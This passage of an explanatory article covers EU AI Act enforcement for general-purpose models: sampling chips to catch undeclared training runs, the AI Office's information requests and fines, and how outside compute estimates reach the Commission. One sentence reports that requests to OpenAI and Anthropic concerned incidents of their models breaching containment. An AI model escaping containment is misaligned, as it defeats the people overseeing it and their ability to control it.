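Shavit's proposal to monitor the chips themselves follows from this gap. A regulator can't test a model it doesn't know exists, but it can look for the hardware that a large run needs. Inspectors would need to check only a small sample. If an undeclared run used 1% of all registered chips, and each chip had kept a snapshot of the weights it was training, checking 500 chips at random would find at least one from that run 99% of the time. Such inspections would give far stronger evidence than any estimate from benchmark scores, but they would require much more from governments and chip makers. Erben and colleagues' checks would be cheaper and could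 start now, but they would mostly catch careless or inconsistent reports.

### Asking for information and proving a breach

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. The office can request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also order a model off the market.

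A request for information needs weaker evidence than a fine. Answering one takes a developer some staff time, so an estimate that makes a breach plausible is reason enough to send it. For example, with a 3× error, an estimate of 7×10^24 FLOP gives a 30% chance that the model crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. To fine a developer for failing to notify, the Commission must establish that the model did cross the threshold, and the developer could challenge an estimate that relies on an assumed token count or a curve fitted to other companies' models. Chip logs, cloud bills and training records are much better evidence for that, and the main use of an outside estimate is to show the Commission where to ask for them.

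A request also adds to the risk a developer takes by under-reporting compute. The request must warn the developer that incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can lead to fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

Outsiders can bring an estimate to the Commission in several ways. A panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert, and the Commission says the panel's expertise includes measuring compute. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which is a much lower bar than proof. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's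 first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or 29 August, according to Mondaq. Some went to developers of advanced models and covered safety, security and independent evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. The Commission called the requests a preliminary step.

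Later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents in which their models had breached containment. The scientific panel contributed questions to those requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026). None of the public accounts mentions a dispute over a developer's compute figure. The requests for training-data summaries could still help with such a dispute, because the summary must state whether a model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

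The Commission may not need to prove a compute figure in the hardest cases, because it can classify a model on its capabilities instead. Benchmark scores are then direct evidence, and converting them into a training compute estimate would only add error.
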